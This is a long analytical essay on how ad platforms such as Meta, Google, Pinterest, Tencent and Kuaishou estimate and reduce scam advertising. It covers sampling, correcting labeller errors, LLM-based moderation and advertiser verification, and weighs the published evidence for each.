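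Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and cited the 159 million ads it had taken down, its identity checks for advertisers and its use of AI to detect fake celebrity endorsements. Stone had said in December 2025 that advertisers Meta considered verified accounted for 70% of its revenue, up from 55% in 2024. That figure is also a share of revenue, so it doesn't show what proportion of advertisers Meta has checked.

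If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be more than $12 billion based on 2025 revenue. In the internal documents, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, and staff wrote that the company's revenue from higher-risk scam ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement.

Larger penalties can make a lower threshold profitable. If a wrongful ban costs Meta 19 times as much as a missed fraudster, and the cost of a miss then rises fivefold, the best threshold falls from 95% to 19 / (19 + 5), or 79%. The effect would be weaker if a fine depended on the quality of Meta's procedures, because stopping one more fraudster might not reduce the fine. Taiwan instead set a fine of $180,000 for each scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring the rule would exceed the company's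 profit there, and Meta complied. The penalty still depends on someone finding the ads, and in 2025 Taiwan fined Meta for only four violations, about $590,000 in total.

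## Estimating how much violating advertising gets through

A fine for each scam ad, like Taiwan's, applies only to the ads that someone finds. The platform can't use its classifier to count the rest, because a missed violation scores below the threshold and looks the same in the platform's records as a permitted ad. If every score were an accurate probability, the scores of all approved ads would add up to the expected number of violations among them, but that total would still leave out most scams that the training labels treat as permitted.

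Removal figures also leave out the violating ads that were never caught. Meta's "proactive rate" is the share of removals that the company found before any user reported them. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 violating ads, 970 of which it found itself. Its proactive rate is 97%. If another 10,000 violating ads are still running, it has caught only 9% of the total, but its proactive rate would still be 97% if a million were running. The rate can also rise without any improvement in detection, as Meta's *Proactive rate* acknowledges, for instance when spammers post millions of copies of a link that the software already recognises.

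In 2021, Facebook found over 97% of the hate speech posts it removed before users reported them, up from 23.6% when the company first published this rate. Rosen (2021), then Facebook's head of integrity, conceded in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He wanted people to judge the company instead on prevalence, the share of content views that were of hate speech, which Facebook put at about 0.05%.

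### Sampling ads at random

A platform can estimate prevalence by having experts review a random sample of running ads, whatever their classifier scores. If 0.1% of ads violate the policy, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 10 violations. Finding exactly 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%, so a drop to five in the next sample could easily be chance. Narrowing the interval to within 10% of the estimate would take about 380 violations, or 380,000 expert reviews.

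A sample of 10,000 ads could plausibly contain no violations even if up to about 0.03% of all ads broke the rules. Meta therefore publishes only an upper limit for rare violations, such as "at most 0.05%" of views for terrorist propaganda on Facebook in late 2021.

The platform can also estimate recall by having experts review a sample of blocked ads. Suppose it blocks 100,000 ads, of which experts judge 90% to be violations, and runs 9.9 million others with an estimated prevalence of 0.1%. It has caught 90,000 violating ads and missed about 9,900, for a recall of 90%. With the uncertainty about prevalence alone, recall could be anywhere from 83% to 95%. Outsiders can rarely do this calculation, which is why the audit of Facebook's political ads counted misses only on pages that were clearly political.

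### Sampling by score

In a simple random sample, the experts spend most of their time on harmless ads. A platform can find more violations by sampling high-scoring ads more often. It then gives each sampled ad a weight equal to 1 divided by its chance of selection, so an ad with a 1 in 2 chance counts as two ads, and one with a 1 in 198 chance counts as 198. These weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimate is still right on average.

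How much this helps depends on the classifier. Suppose a million ads are running and 1,000 of them violate the policy. The classifier gives 10,000 ads a high score, and experts check 5,000 of those and 5,000 of the other 990,000.

| | Score identifies most violations | Score identifies half |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among high-scoring ads | 900 | 500 |
| Violations among low-scoring ads | 100 | 500 |
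| High-scoring violations in the sample, on average | 450 | 250 |
| Low-scoring violations in the sample, on average | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Standard error of the estimated total | 143 | 315 |
| Standard error with simple random sampling | 315 | 315 |

In the first case, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) falls by more than half. In the second, experts find 25 times as many violations as they would in a simple random sample, but the estimate is no more precise, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring ads. The method is least reliable for violations that the classifier fails to recognise. Even in the first case, about 60% of samples would contain none of the 100 low-scoring violations and would give an estimate near 900.

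*Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar system already in use at Google. It grouped ads by language, by whether they were new, recently blocked or neither, and by the combined score of Google's models. Experts checked some ads from every score group. To choose ads within a group, the system divided each ad's number of views by a random number between 0 and 1 and took those with the highest results. Popular ads were usually chosen, but any ad could be. Compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose, this method increased the experts' effective impact by 50% and produced unbiased measurements about ten times sooner.

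Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, now makes such estimates daily. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which covers the platform's content generally rather than ads in particular. It selects each item with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

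The constant gives every item some chance of selection. For the same number of labels, sampling by both risk score and views found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. In a simulation, it also made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. Relying much more heavily on the score made the estimate less reliable, because a few items with very large weights dominated it. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated score less accurate, the estimates stayed unbiased but the intervals widened by up to 63%. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with other evidence.

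### Counting ads or counting views

Pinterest measures prevalence by views rather than by items. Suppose a million ads receive a billion views, and 1,000 of the ads violate policy. If 990 of these get 100 views each and the other ten get a million each, violating ads make up 0.1% of ads but about 1% of views. Removing the ten popular ones would cut the violating share of views by 99% but barely change the violating share of ads.

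Counting views better measures what people see, while counting ads is more useful for estimating how often review makes the wrong decision. Neither measures harm directly, since one view of an investment scam can cost someone their savings. Dobi and colleagues also suggest measuring the share of users who see at least one violation in a day. If violating ads made up 0.1% of views, those views were spread at random, and everyone saw 50 ads a day, about one person in 20 would see a violating ad each day.

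Calculating prevalence from the European Commission's totals for Meta (millions of scam ads and billions of views) would require dividing the number of scam ads by the number of all ads, or their views by all views.

### Correcting for a labeller's mistakes

Pinterest can afford daily estimates because a language model does most of the labelling, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The model makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Its sensitivity is another name for its recall, and its specificity is the share of permitted items that it correctly leaves unflagged. Flags come from both groups, so

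flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a model with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of ads, the corrected prevalence is 0.01 / 0.79, or 1.27%. If specificity is 98.5%, the estimate falls to 0.64%, about half as much. At 98%, the estimate is zero, because every flag could be a false alarm.

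Measuring specificity that precisely takes a lot of work. Even if experts checked 10,000 permitted ads and the model got 99% of them right, the 95% interval for specificity would be about 98.8% to 99.2%. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from 1.0% to 1.5%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity.

False alarms matter even more when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if the true prevalence is 0.1%, a model that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted items would give an estimated prevalence of 0.19%. They therefore write prompts mainly to reduce false alarms. They normally publish the uncorrected figure and apply the correction only when false alarms make up too much of it, or when the model's bias grows large enough to be mistaken for a real change in prevalence.

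The correction is also unreliable in some cases. If the flag rate is lower than the false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces with zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the result becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If a model flags nothing, no correction can recover the true prevalence, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) found with a model that checked transaction software.

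The correction can also be wrong because sensitivity measured on familiar scams may not apply to new ones. Suppose 1% of ads violate the policy in familiar ways, and another 1% in a way the model never flags. With 80% sensitivity on the familiar kind and 99% specificity, the model flags 1.78% of all ads. The correction then gives a prevalence of about 1%, half the true figure.

Pinterest has people check a random part of the same daily sample, so that the measured error rates reflect what users see. This would reveal unfamiliar violations that the model missed, unless the people checking missed them too.

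### When every reviewer makes the same mistake

Meta has at least two people label each item in its prevalence samples, with a third to break ties. This works well against random mistakes. If each person independently missed 10% of violations, the group would miss only 2.8%. But Meta's reviewers all follow the same operational guidelines. If those guidelines allow ads with fake celebrities, the first two reviewers will both pass them, and there will be no tie for the third to break.

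Outside auditors may not catch this either. In 2022 the accounting firm EY concluded that Meta had calculated its published enforcement figures fairly, in all material respects, but Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes EY's statement that it gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how the company identified and labelled violations. An auditor could therefore correctly approve a prevalence figure of 0.1% even if it left out a whole category of scams.

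High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right. In *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026) measure agreement and correctness separately. If reviewers agree with one another but often disagree with a reference set labelled by specialists, they are probably all misunderstanding the policy in the same way. Pinterest uses the reference set to test both its reviewers and the models that label its prevalence samples.

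The specialists apply the written policy, though, so their labels can't show what it leaves out. Even if they labeled every ad correctly, they would count as permitted the 77% of scams in the Singapore police's sample that broke only the spirit of Meta's policy. If the same proportion held across the platform, which the police sample can't establish, the measured prevalence of scams would be less than a quarter of the true figure.

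Adding more models doesn't guarantee independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models judge 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges often accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves, especially from models by the same company.

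Switching to another type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built to make decisions and found that both made many of the same errors. The models may have read the rules too literally, or the human raters may have followed unstated conventions. A platform that uses one language model to produce distilled labels and a similar one to estimate prevalence could therefore miss the same scams in both tasks.

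### The Agreement Trap

Agreement with reviewers is a poor test of whether a decision is right if reviewers can make the same mistake. O'Herlihy and Català's *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (April 2026) proposes checking instead whether the decision can be derived from the written rules. The study used more than 193,000 decisions that a model made about Reddit content, not ads, and none of the decisions took effect.

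O'Herlihy and Català point out that rules sometimes allow either decision. If a moderator removes a borderline post and a model approves it, counting the model's decision as an error treats one reasonable reading of the rules as the only correct one, which they call the Agreement Trap.

Their auditor is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It receives the post, the rules of Reddit and of the particular community, relevant precedents, and the decision to approve or remove. It must cite a rule, say whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, and then rate the decision as clearly defensible, plausibly defensible or indefensible. Two indices summarise the results:

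- Defensibility Index = decisions rated clearly or plausibly defensible / all decisions
- Ambiguity Index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support / all decisions

The table compares these with the model's F1 against human moderators' decisions. The random sample has 26,902 decisions. The other sample has 19,899 and deliberately includes more disputed cases.

| | Random sample | More disputed cases |
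|---|---|---|
| F1 against human decisions | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| Defensibility Index | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Ambiguity Index | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Share of apparent missed violations rated defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |

O'Herlihy and Català attribute the gap of 33 to 47 points between F1 and defensibility to measuring agreement. Much of the gap arises because F1 leaves out posts that both the model and the moderator approved, while the Defensibility Index counts every decision. In the sample with more disputed cases, the model disagreed with moderators 6,760 times and agreed with them on 66% of decisions. Using that agreement rate instead of F1 reduces the gap from 33 points to 21.

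The Ambiguity Index has a similar problem. Nearly nine in ten indefensible decisions also counted as ambiguous, perhaps only because the opposite decision was the right one. Those cases would account for roughly a third of the index.

A better experiment tested whether the auditor responds to the rules at all. The auditor reviewed the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large community, with three versions of the community's rules.

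| Rules given to the auditor | Defensibility Index | Ambiguity Index |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Titles and short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

More detailed rules reduced uncertainty, as expected if the auditor was using them. Most of the reduction came from adding short descriptions. An ad platform could use the same test to find policies that need clearer wording.

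### Can a model-run audit escape the trap?

The audit does avoid one kind of shared mistake, because an auditor that reads a clear rule correctly can notice when moderators misread it, even if everyone else agrees with them. About 6% of decisions matched the moderator's but were indefensible according to the auditor.

The index doesn't help when the rule itself is flawed. O'Herlihy and Català say that some of the defensible disagreements arose because moderators applied unwritten norms. The model may have been right to ignore those norms on Reddit, but in ad review they might be the intended policy. If one of the Singapore scams broke only the spirit of Meta's policy, approving it would count as defensible, and a vaguer policy would make more approvals defensible. The index could therefore reach 100% while scams kept running.

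The evidence that the auditor reads rules correctly is also limited. O'Herlihy and Català acknowledge that their indices may reflect the auditor's preferences. They reply that an auditor that favoured the moderating model would rate few of that model's decisions as defensible. This seems backwards, since an auditor with that bias would rate more of them as defensible. In a calibration exercise described in an appendix, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as both moderator and auditor, leaving tests with a different auditor to future work.

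Their human check is more persuasive but small. Ratings from 121 people correlated at 0.66 with the auditor's, but they covered only 30 cases, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The auditor was also inconsistent. It was run 1,000 times on each of 100 cases, half of them picked for being unstable. In 44 of the 100, it rated the same decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs.

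O'Herlihy and Català also tested 77 decisions with faulty justifications. They report that their safeguards detected 54, but elsewhere say that 39 escaped detection, which would leave only 38 detected. All 39 were approvals of content that moderators had removed, which in ad review would be missed violations. Their justifications cited real rules that didn't support approval.

O'Herlihy and Català propose letting software act alone only in communities where at least 90% of decisions are defensible and at most 15% are ambiguous. This would cover 78.6% of decisions and reduce the indefensible share from 5.66% to 2.72%. They call this a 64.9% reduction in risk, though the drop between those two rates is 52%. Both rates come from the same auditor, so any violation it consistently misjudges would be missing from both.

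### Using a separate standard

An audit can reveal gaps in the guidelines only if it uses some evidence that doesn't come from them. In 2011, Google had senior experts re-check ordinary reviewers' verdicts. It also regularly ran large surveys of people outside the review team, because paid experts might not see ads the way users do. Sculley and colleagues report that the two groups' overall results agreed strongly. But a convincing scam may look honest to users too, so an auditor would also need facts from outside the ad, such as whether a celebrity agreed to endorse a product or whether customers received what they paid for.

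A platform could give the same random sample of 10,000 ads to two groups of reviewers. The first would apply the usual guidelines. The second would work only from the policy's purpose and the outside facts, without seeing the first group's verdicts. If the first group found 10 violations and the second found the same 10 plus 30 more, the estimated prevalence would be 0.1% under the guidelines and 0.4% under the intended policy.

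The second group's verdicts would be less consistent, since people often disagree about a policy's purpose, as Facebook users did about which ads were political. Requiring a yes or no on every ad would hide this disagreement. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models apply moderation rules, allows the answer that the rules don't settle a case. If auditors found 10 clear violations and 15 unsettled cases among 10,000 ads, the platform could report a prevalence of 0.1% to 0.25%, plus sampling error, and publish some of the unsettled cases so outsiders could judge them.

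## Evaluations of remedies

The best test of a remedy would compare the share of ads that violate the intended policy before and after a platform adopts the remedy. Published tests rarely approximate this. Most count a verdict as correct if it matches labels based on the platform's existing guidelines, so they don't credit a remedy for catching violations those guidelines omit. Most also use a fixed set of ads, so advertisers have no chance to respond to the remedy.

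### Reviewing one ad from each cluster

A large model can apply a policy without thousands of human labels, but running one on every ad was too expensive for Google in 2024. Qiao and colleagues instead sent the model about one image in a thousand and copied its labels to near-identical images. Their system first gathered candidates, such as images that resembled known violations or came from accounts with past violations. It then removed duplicates, grouped similar images into clusters and sent the model one image from each cluster.

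This system had about twice the recall of an older model. That ratio can be calculated without knowing how many violations exist, because the total is the same for both systems, but it doesn't give the actual recall, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. The first step also limits recall, because an image never reaches the language model if it resembles no known violation, comes from a clean account and gets a low score from older models.

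Clustering makes each mistake affect more ads. Suppose there are 100,000 violating ads and the model misses 5% of those it reviews. If it reviewed them one by one and made independent errors, about 5,000 would get through, give or take 70. If it instead made one decision for each of 100 clusters of 1,000 ads, the average would still be 5,000, but the typical deviation would rise to about 2,200. About one time in 35, the model would miss ten or more clusters and let through at least 10,000 ads. Wrongly rejecting a permitted ad would also block all the near-copies in its cluster.

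These mistakes can also last. The system skips images that the language model has already reviewed, so the model doesn't re-examine a violation it missed. Past labels also help to choose the next candidates, so one wrongly flagged image can cause the system to select other harmless images like it. Having a person check one more ad from each of the largest clusters would help guard against these problems with little extra work.

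Qiao and colleagues don't say who decided which labels were correct. *Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads with LLM-Assisted Textual Descriptions* evaluates a related Google system that compares ad images with written descriptions of violations. The paper reports 90.8% precision and a "relative recall" of 63.4%, against 48.2% for the baseline. The test covered only ads that the models had flagged, so a violation that they all missed didn't lower any model's score.

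### Putting the policy in the prompt

Google next worked on helping a model keep up with new violations. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant examples and adds them to the model's prompt. Staff can enforce a policy against a new kind of scam by adding examples of it instead of retraining a classifier. Li and colleagues report that this takes days and generalises better than traditional models, but their abstract gives no error rates. The speed is valuable, though someone still has to recognise the first examples as violations.

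Retrieval also depends on what counts as similar. A fraudulent loan ad may look more like an honest loan ad than like any other fraudulent ad. *Case as Judge* (2026) raises this objection to matching raw examples, and instead retrieves precedents using notes about the evidence that matters to the policy. When the policy changes, a platform can update the library of cases without changing the model. In the paper's tests on two policy settings, this method did better than fine-tuning and other retrieval methods.

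A simpler approach is to give the model the written policy itself. This removes human labels as a proxy for the policy, but the wording of the prompt becomes a new one. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the wording matters by having GPT-4o-mini classify 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform, using different versions of the same policy. Moderators had already labelled each request as permitted or as a particular kind of violation.

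A prompt with altered punctuation and a more concise one were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but they led to different verdicts on some requests. With error rates of about 21%, the verdicts could differ on up to about 42% of requests if the two prompts never led to errors on the same ones. An ad platform that made similar edits to its prompt could therefore start blocking some honest advertisers and approving some violating ads without any change in its overall accuracy.

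Adding detail and examples to the policy raised average accuracy, though the gain varied by category. But adding the legal text mostly didn't help in Gui and colleagues' study of influencers. One possible reason is that the models had already learned roughly what Dutch law counts as advertising, whereas they couldn't have learned one company's internal rules.

Palla and colleagues also worry that platforms will start writing policies to suit the model. A ban on the word "guaranteed" is easier for a model to apply than a ban on giving a false impression of safety. If a platform replaced the second rule with the first, the model's measured accuracy would probably rise, even though the new rule would be further from what the platform wanted.

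Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that models should only assist human moderators. A platform's prompt ranks below the model developer's own instructions, and the content under review can contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. The second problem is serious for advertising, because the people who write the content have the most to gain from a wrong verdict. However, they did not test their position experimentally, and human reviewers can also fail. TikTok said that a single human moderator approved all 16 false election ads in Global Witness's first Irish test.

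*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the advertising technology company Zefr, compared AI models with professional reviewers at identifying which of 1,500 social media videos were unsuitable for ads to appear beside. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash found 98% of the unsuitable videos, about the same as the reviewers' 97%, and cost $56 compared with $974. But the published precision implies that Gemini wrongly flagged about 23% of the suitable videos, while the reviewers wrongly flagged about 2%.

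Part of the reason may be how the researchers combined the model's answers. They split each category into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video featured alcohol, and flagged the video if any answer was yes. With ten questions and a 1% chance of a false yes on each, about 10% of harmless videos would be flagged. People also had an advantage because a senior colleague scored them by checking a sample of their work, presumably under the same guidelines. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

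### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

Another remedy is to train a model on why an ad breaks the policy. *BLM-Guard*, published in February 2026, describes such a system for short video ads at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The system picks three frames from a set of 16 in each video, choosing those that best match descriptions of seven kinds of risk. A large model then describes the frames and the speech, looks for violations, explains their cause and gives a verdict. A smaller Qwen model learns from these worked examples, and an extra term in its training encourages it to mention the relevant rule.

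Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward made of three parts:

*R* = *R*_rule + *R*_format + *R*_critique.

The first part is 1 if the model names both the right area of risk and the right type of violation, 0.5 if it names only the right area, and 0 otherwise. The second part rewards the required format. For the third part, another model writes criteria for each ad, such as whether the reasoning identifies the cause of the risk, and scores the answer against them. This third part is a rubric reward and has the weaknesses that Mahmoud and colleagues found in such rewards.

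| Training | Area and type both correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 worked examples | 76.8% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| 5,000 worked examples with rule guidance | 78.3% | 88.2% | 85.3% |
| Plus rule and format rewards | 80.1% | 91.5% | 87.4% |
| Plus critique reward | 91.4% | 97.6% | 96.2% |

The critique reward produced by far the largest gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from better reasoning. The critic is given the correct label and awards a full score only if the model's conclusion is right, so the critique reward also rewards the model a second time for matching the label.

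The benchmark is probably easier than real ad review. It consists of ads that professional moderators had labelled, ads that existing rules had flagged, and popular ads with few complaints, which serve as examples of compliance. The first two groups probably contain few violations of the kinds that the platform had always missed. The third might even include convincing scams, since victims who don't realise they have been deceived don't complain.

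The published figures conflict on how many non-risky ads the system would block. One column gives its accuracy on ads with no risk as 98.6%, but another gives its recall on non-risky ads as 78.1%, lower than that of five of the eight comparison models. If 1% of a million ads broke the rules, the system would wrongly block about 14,000 ads at the first rate and 217,000 at the second. The lower figure is also consistent with the published precision only if about 90% of the test ads were risky. The same calculation for one of the comparison models gives 6%, though both should have been tested on the same ads. Some of these columns must be wrong or mislabelled.

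### Correcting labels after a policy changes

A new policy makes old labels unreliable, because ads that reviewers once correctly passed may now be violations. In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe how Tencent dealt with this for five new policies, including bans on exploiting parents' anxiety about exams and on making people anxious about their looks. They had 32,700 examples for the new policies, compared with 168,000 violations of older policies and 480,000 compliant ads.

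The system reviews old labels through a debate between models. One model generates arguments that an ad violates the new policy, a second generates a defence, and a third looks up the relevant clauses and examples before giving a verdict. One ad promised to teach six years of primary school maths in 15 days. The defence described this as a rhetorical device, but the verdict was that words such as "shortcut" broke the policy on tutoring. The verdict and the reasoning then become the target for further training.

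A Qwen model trained only on examples of the new policies learned to recognise them but forgot the old ones. Its recall on old violations was 43%, compared with 86% for a model trained on the old labels. The full system reached 84% recall on both old and new violations. When the debating models gave verdicts without reasons, precision on the new policies fell from 79.5% to 71.5% and recall from 83.6% to 74.2%. Because this comparison varied the reasons themselves, it is better evidence of their value than Kuaishou's experiment.

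A final round of training revisits ads that the model passes despite assigning them a fairly high probability of violating a new policy. This can correct errors where the model is uncertain, but it misses violations to which the model assigns a very low probability.

Ji and colleagues also ran a trial on Tencent's live platform, in which human experts checked the results:

| | Existing system | New system |
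|---|---|---|
| Missed violations | 1.42% | 0.92% |
| Wrongful blocks | 0.35% | 0.32% |
| Ads handled without a person | 68.5% | 76.2% |

Missed violations and wrongful blocks both fell, whereas lowering a threshold would have reduced missed violations but increased wrongful blocks. The system therefore seems to have become better at distinguishing violating ads from compliant ones. The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because Ji and colleagues don't say what the 1.42% is a share of. If it is a share of approved ads, the new system stopped another 5,000 violations per million approvals. If it is a share of violating ads, and 1% of ads violate, the new system stopped about 50 more per million ads submitted. They also don't report how many ads the trial covered or how long it lasted, so the small drop in wrongful blocks could be due to chance.

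The trial provides little evidence about how advertisers would adapt to the new system, because only a small part of the platform's traffic went to it and advertisers had little reason to learn its weaknesses. Ji and colleagues also tested it on 2,000 ads with disguised wording or blurred images. Its recall fell from 84% on ordinary ads to 78% on these, while the recall of an ordinary fine-tuned model fell from 71% to 44%. But the researchers already knew about these disguises, and nobody had designed them to beat this system.

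### Writing a better policy

Better labels won't fix a weak written policy. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can draft the missing rules. Starting from a one-sentence description, the system searches the web, extracts rules from what it finds, removes duplicates and weak rules, and sorts the rest into sections. After three rounds, another model uses the result to judge content.

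One test used ads from Taboola, which places ads on news sites. The researchers replaced only one section of a policy written by experts. GPT-4o then judged whether each ad, consisting of text and a thumbnail image, complied. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 score when it answered once per ad.

| Section | Removed | One sentence | Drafted from the web | Written by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 71% | 70% | 73% | 74% |
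| Financial claims | 50% | 55% | 60% | 83% |
| Exploitative content | 79% | 84% | 91% | 92% |
| Offensive content | 71% | 68% | 79% | 89% |

The drafted section was nearly as good as the experts' for exploitative content, but it closed less than a third of the gap for financial claims. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the company's particular standards for disclaimers, which a web search is unlikely to find. For misrepresentation, even the experts' section raised F1 by less than three points over having no section, possibly because spotting a false claim requires facts about the product, which no policy can supply.

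The smaller differences may be due to chance. All the published scores for offensive ads match whole numbers out of 28, which suggests that the test had only about 28 such ads. The experts' advantage on them would then be three ads. The gap on financial claims is too large to dismiss as chance.

The test couldn't show whether a draft improved on the experts' policy. An ad counted as a violation if it broke the in-house policy, so if a drafted rule had caught a new kind of scam, the test would have counted that as a false alarm. This matters because the experts' rules come from experience with particular ads. Those printed in the paper, which aren't Taboola's official policy, include bans on images of well-known people who died in the last six months and on sensationalised stories about the Amish. A draft based on the web would lack such rules, but it might include useful ones that the company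 didn't yet know it needed.

Web research can also introduce new proxies. In a separate test on harmful text, the system used a news article about how sex offenders write to draft the rule that sexual messages "often use fewer first-person singular pronouns". The correlation may be real, but avoiding the word "I" doesn't make a message sexual. A person should check whether each drafted rule describes a violation or only something that tends to accompany one.

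### Linking ads and judging advertisers

All these remedies are meant to improve the verdict on an ad, but an advertiser can respond to a better verdict by submitting another ad. Copying verdicts to near-identical images, as Google did in 2024, makes this harder and might have stopped many of the relaunched videos in Hungary, but it works only while the system recognises the copy. Google's published results come from a single 30-day collection of images, so they don't show whether bad advertisers began changing their images more.

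Google's engineers tried judging whole advertisers by their profiles, mainly to identify good advertisers and wrongly block fewer of their ads. The language model could also use information from its training data about the advertiser or its brand, which helps established companies more than new businesses. If a platform used such profiles to block ads instead, most of the wrongly blocked ads would probably come from honest but unknown advertisers.

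### Verifying advertisers in Taiwan and elsewhere

Identity checks take place before ad review and are the only remedy with published evidence of what happened in other markets afterwards. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents, describes what Meta learned when Taiwan required it to verify every advertiser. Before the requirement, Meta had calculated that about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products.

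In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs reported much larger falls over a year, of 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the ministry's figures cover only two kinds of scam and reflect other measures besides verification. Taiwan had also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal for public reports and threatened large fines. Meta's figure is closer to the effect of verification alone, but it is the highest result from the company's tests.

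When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, much of the harm moved to other countries. Many scammers choose several countries for the same ad, and Meta's software showed an ad blocked in Taiwan more often in the others, so the scammers didn't have to adapt. According to a document from March 2025, revenue was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the same would apply to harm.

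Suppose people worldwide see scam ads 10 million times a day, including 1 million times in Taiwan. A 29% cut in Taiwan removes 290,000 views a day. If four-fifths of those reappear in other countries, the worldwide total falls by only 58,000, or 0.6%. Taiwan's regulator would see a clear success, even though regulators elsewhere would see slightly more scams. Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally" to reduce scams instead of relocating them.

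An EU-wide verification requirement would leave scammers fewer places to go than Taiwan's did. In its preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission calls for better verification, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *EU Says Meta Failed to Curb Scam Ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Scammers can also change platforms. *Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams* (2026) reports that Check My Ads, a non-profit that campaigns for compulsory verification, says they do so because platforms have no common standard. This is plausible, but the group gives no figures for how many move.

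Verified advertisers can still run dishonest ads, so Meta's spokesman Andy Stone has a point when he calls verification "not a silver bullet". One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers in Taiwan produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. If this compares totals, advertisers who had submitted their details produced a third of the problematic advertising. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers, but it still blocked or removed 602 million scam-related ads in 2025.

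Meta estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and that it could verify them in any country within six weeks. For comparison, Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026). That figure covers several platforms and includes scams that didn't involve ads, but it excludes other countries and unreported losses.

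The larger cost to Meta would be lost revenue. Staff estimated that blocking unverified advertisers could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%, which would be about $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Some of that money comes from scammers and some from honest businesses that would fail the check or not bother with it. Interaksyon doesn't report the split, so its readers can't work out how many honest advertisers the policy would exclude.

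Meta could limit that cost by starting with new advertisers. In a 2022 analysis, 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or products that Meta considered "low quality". According to Stone, Meta routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they appear. A low-quality product doesn't necessarily violate policy, so the 70% figure overstates the case for blocking new advertisers. But an identity check would at least make it harder for a banned advertiser to return under another name.

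### Strength of evidence and wrongful blocks

| Remedy | Weak point it addresses | What counted as correct | Could advertisers adapt? | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review per cluster (Google) | Scarce labels | Not stated | Yes, but Google published no later results | Higher precision than the older model |
| Retrieved examples (Google) | Outdated labels | Not stated | Unknown | No figures |
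| Policy in the prompt (music platform) | Reliance on labels | Moderators' labels | No | Not reported |
| Rewarding reasons (Kuaishou) | Labels without reasons | The platform's labels | No | 1.4% or 22% of harmless ads |
| Debating old labels (Tencent) | Outdated labels | Experts' checks in a live trial | They had little reason to | Fell from 0.35% to 0.32% |
| Policy drafted from the web (Taboola's ads) | Gaps in the written policy | The in-house policy | No | Not reported separately |
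| Verification (Meta) | Fresh accounts for banned advertisers | Meta's count of scam ads | Yes, and many ads moved abroad | Not measured |

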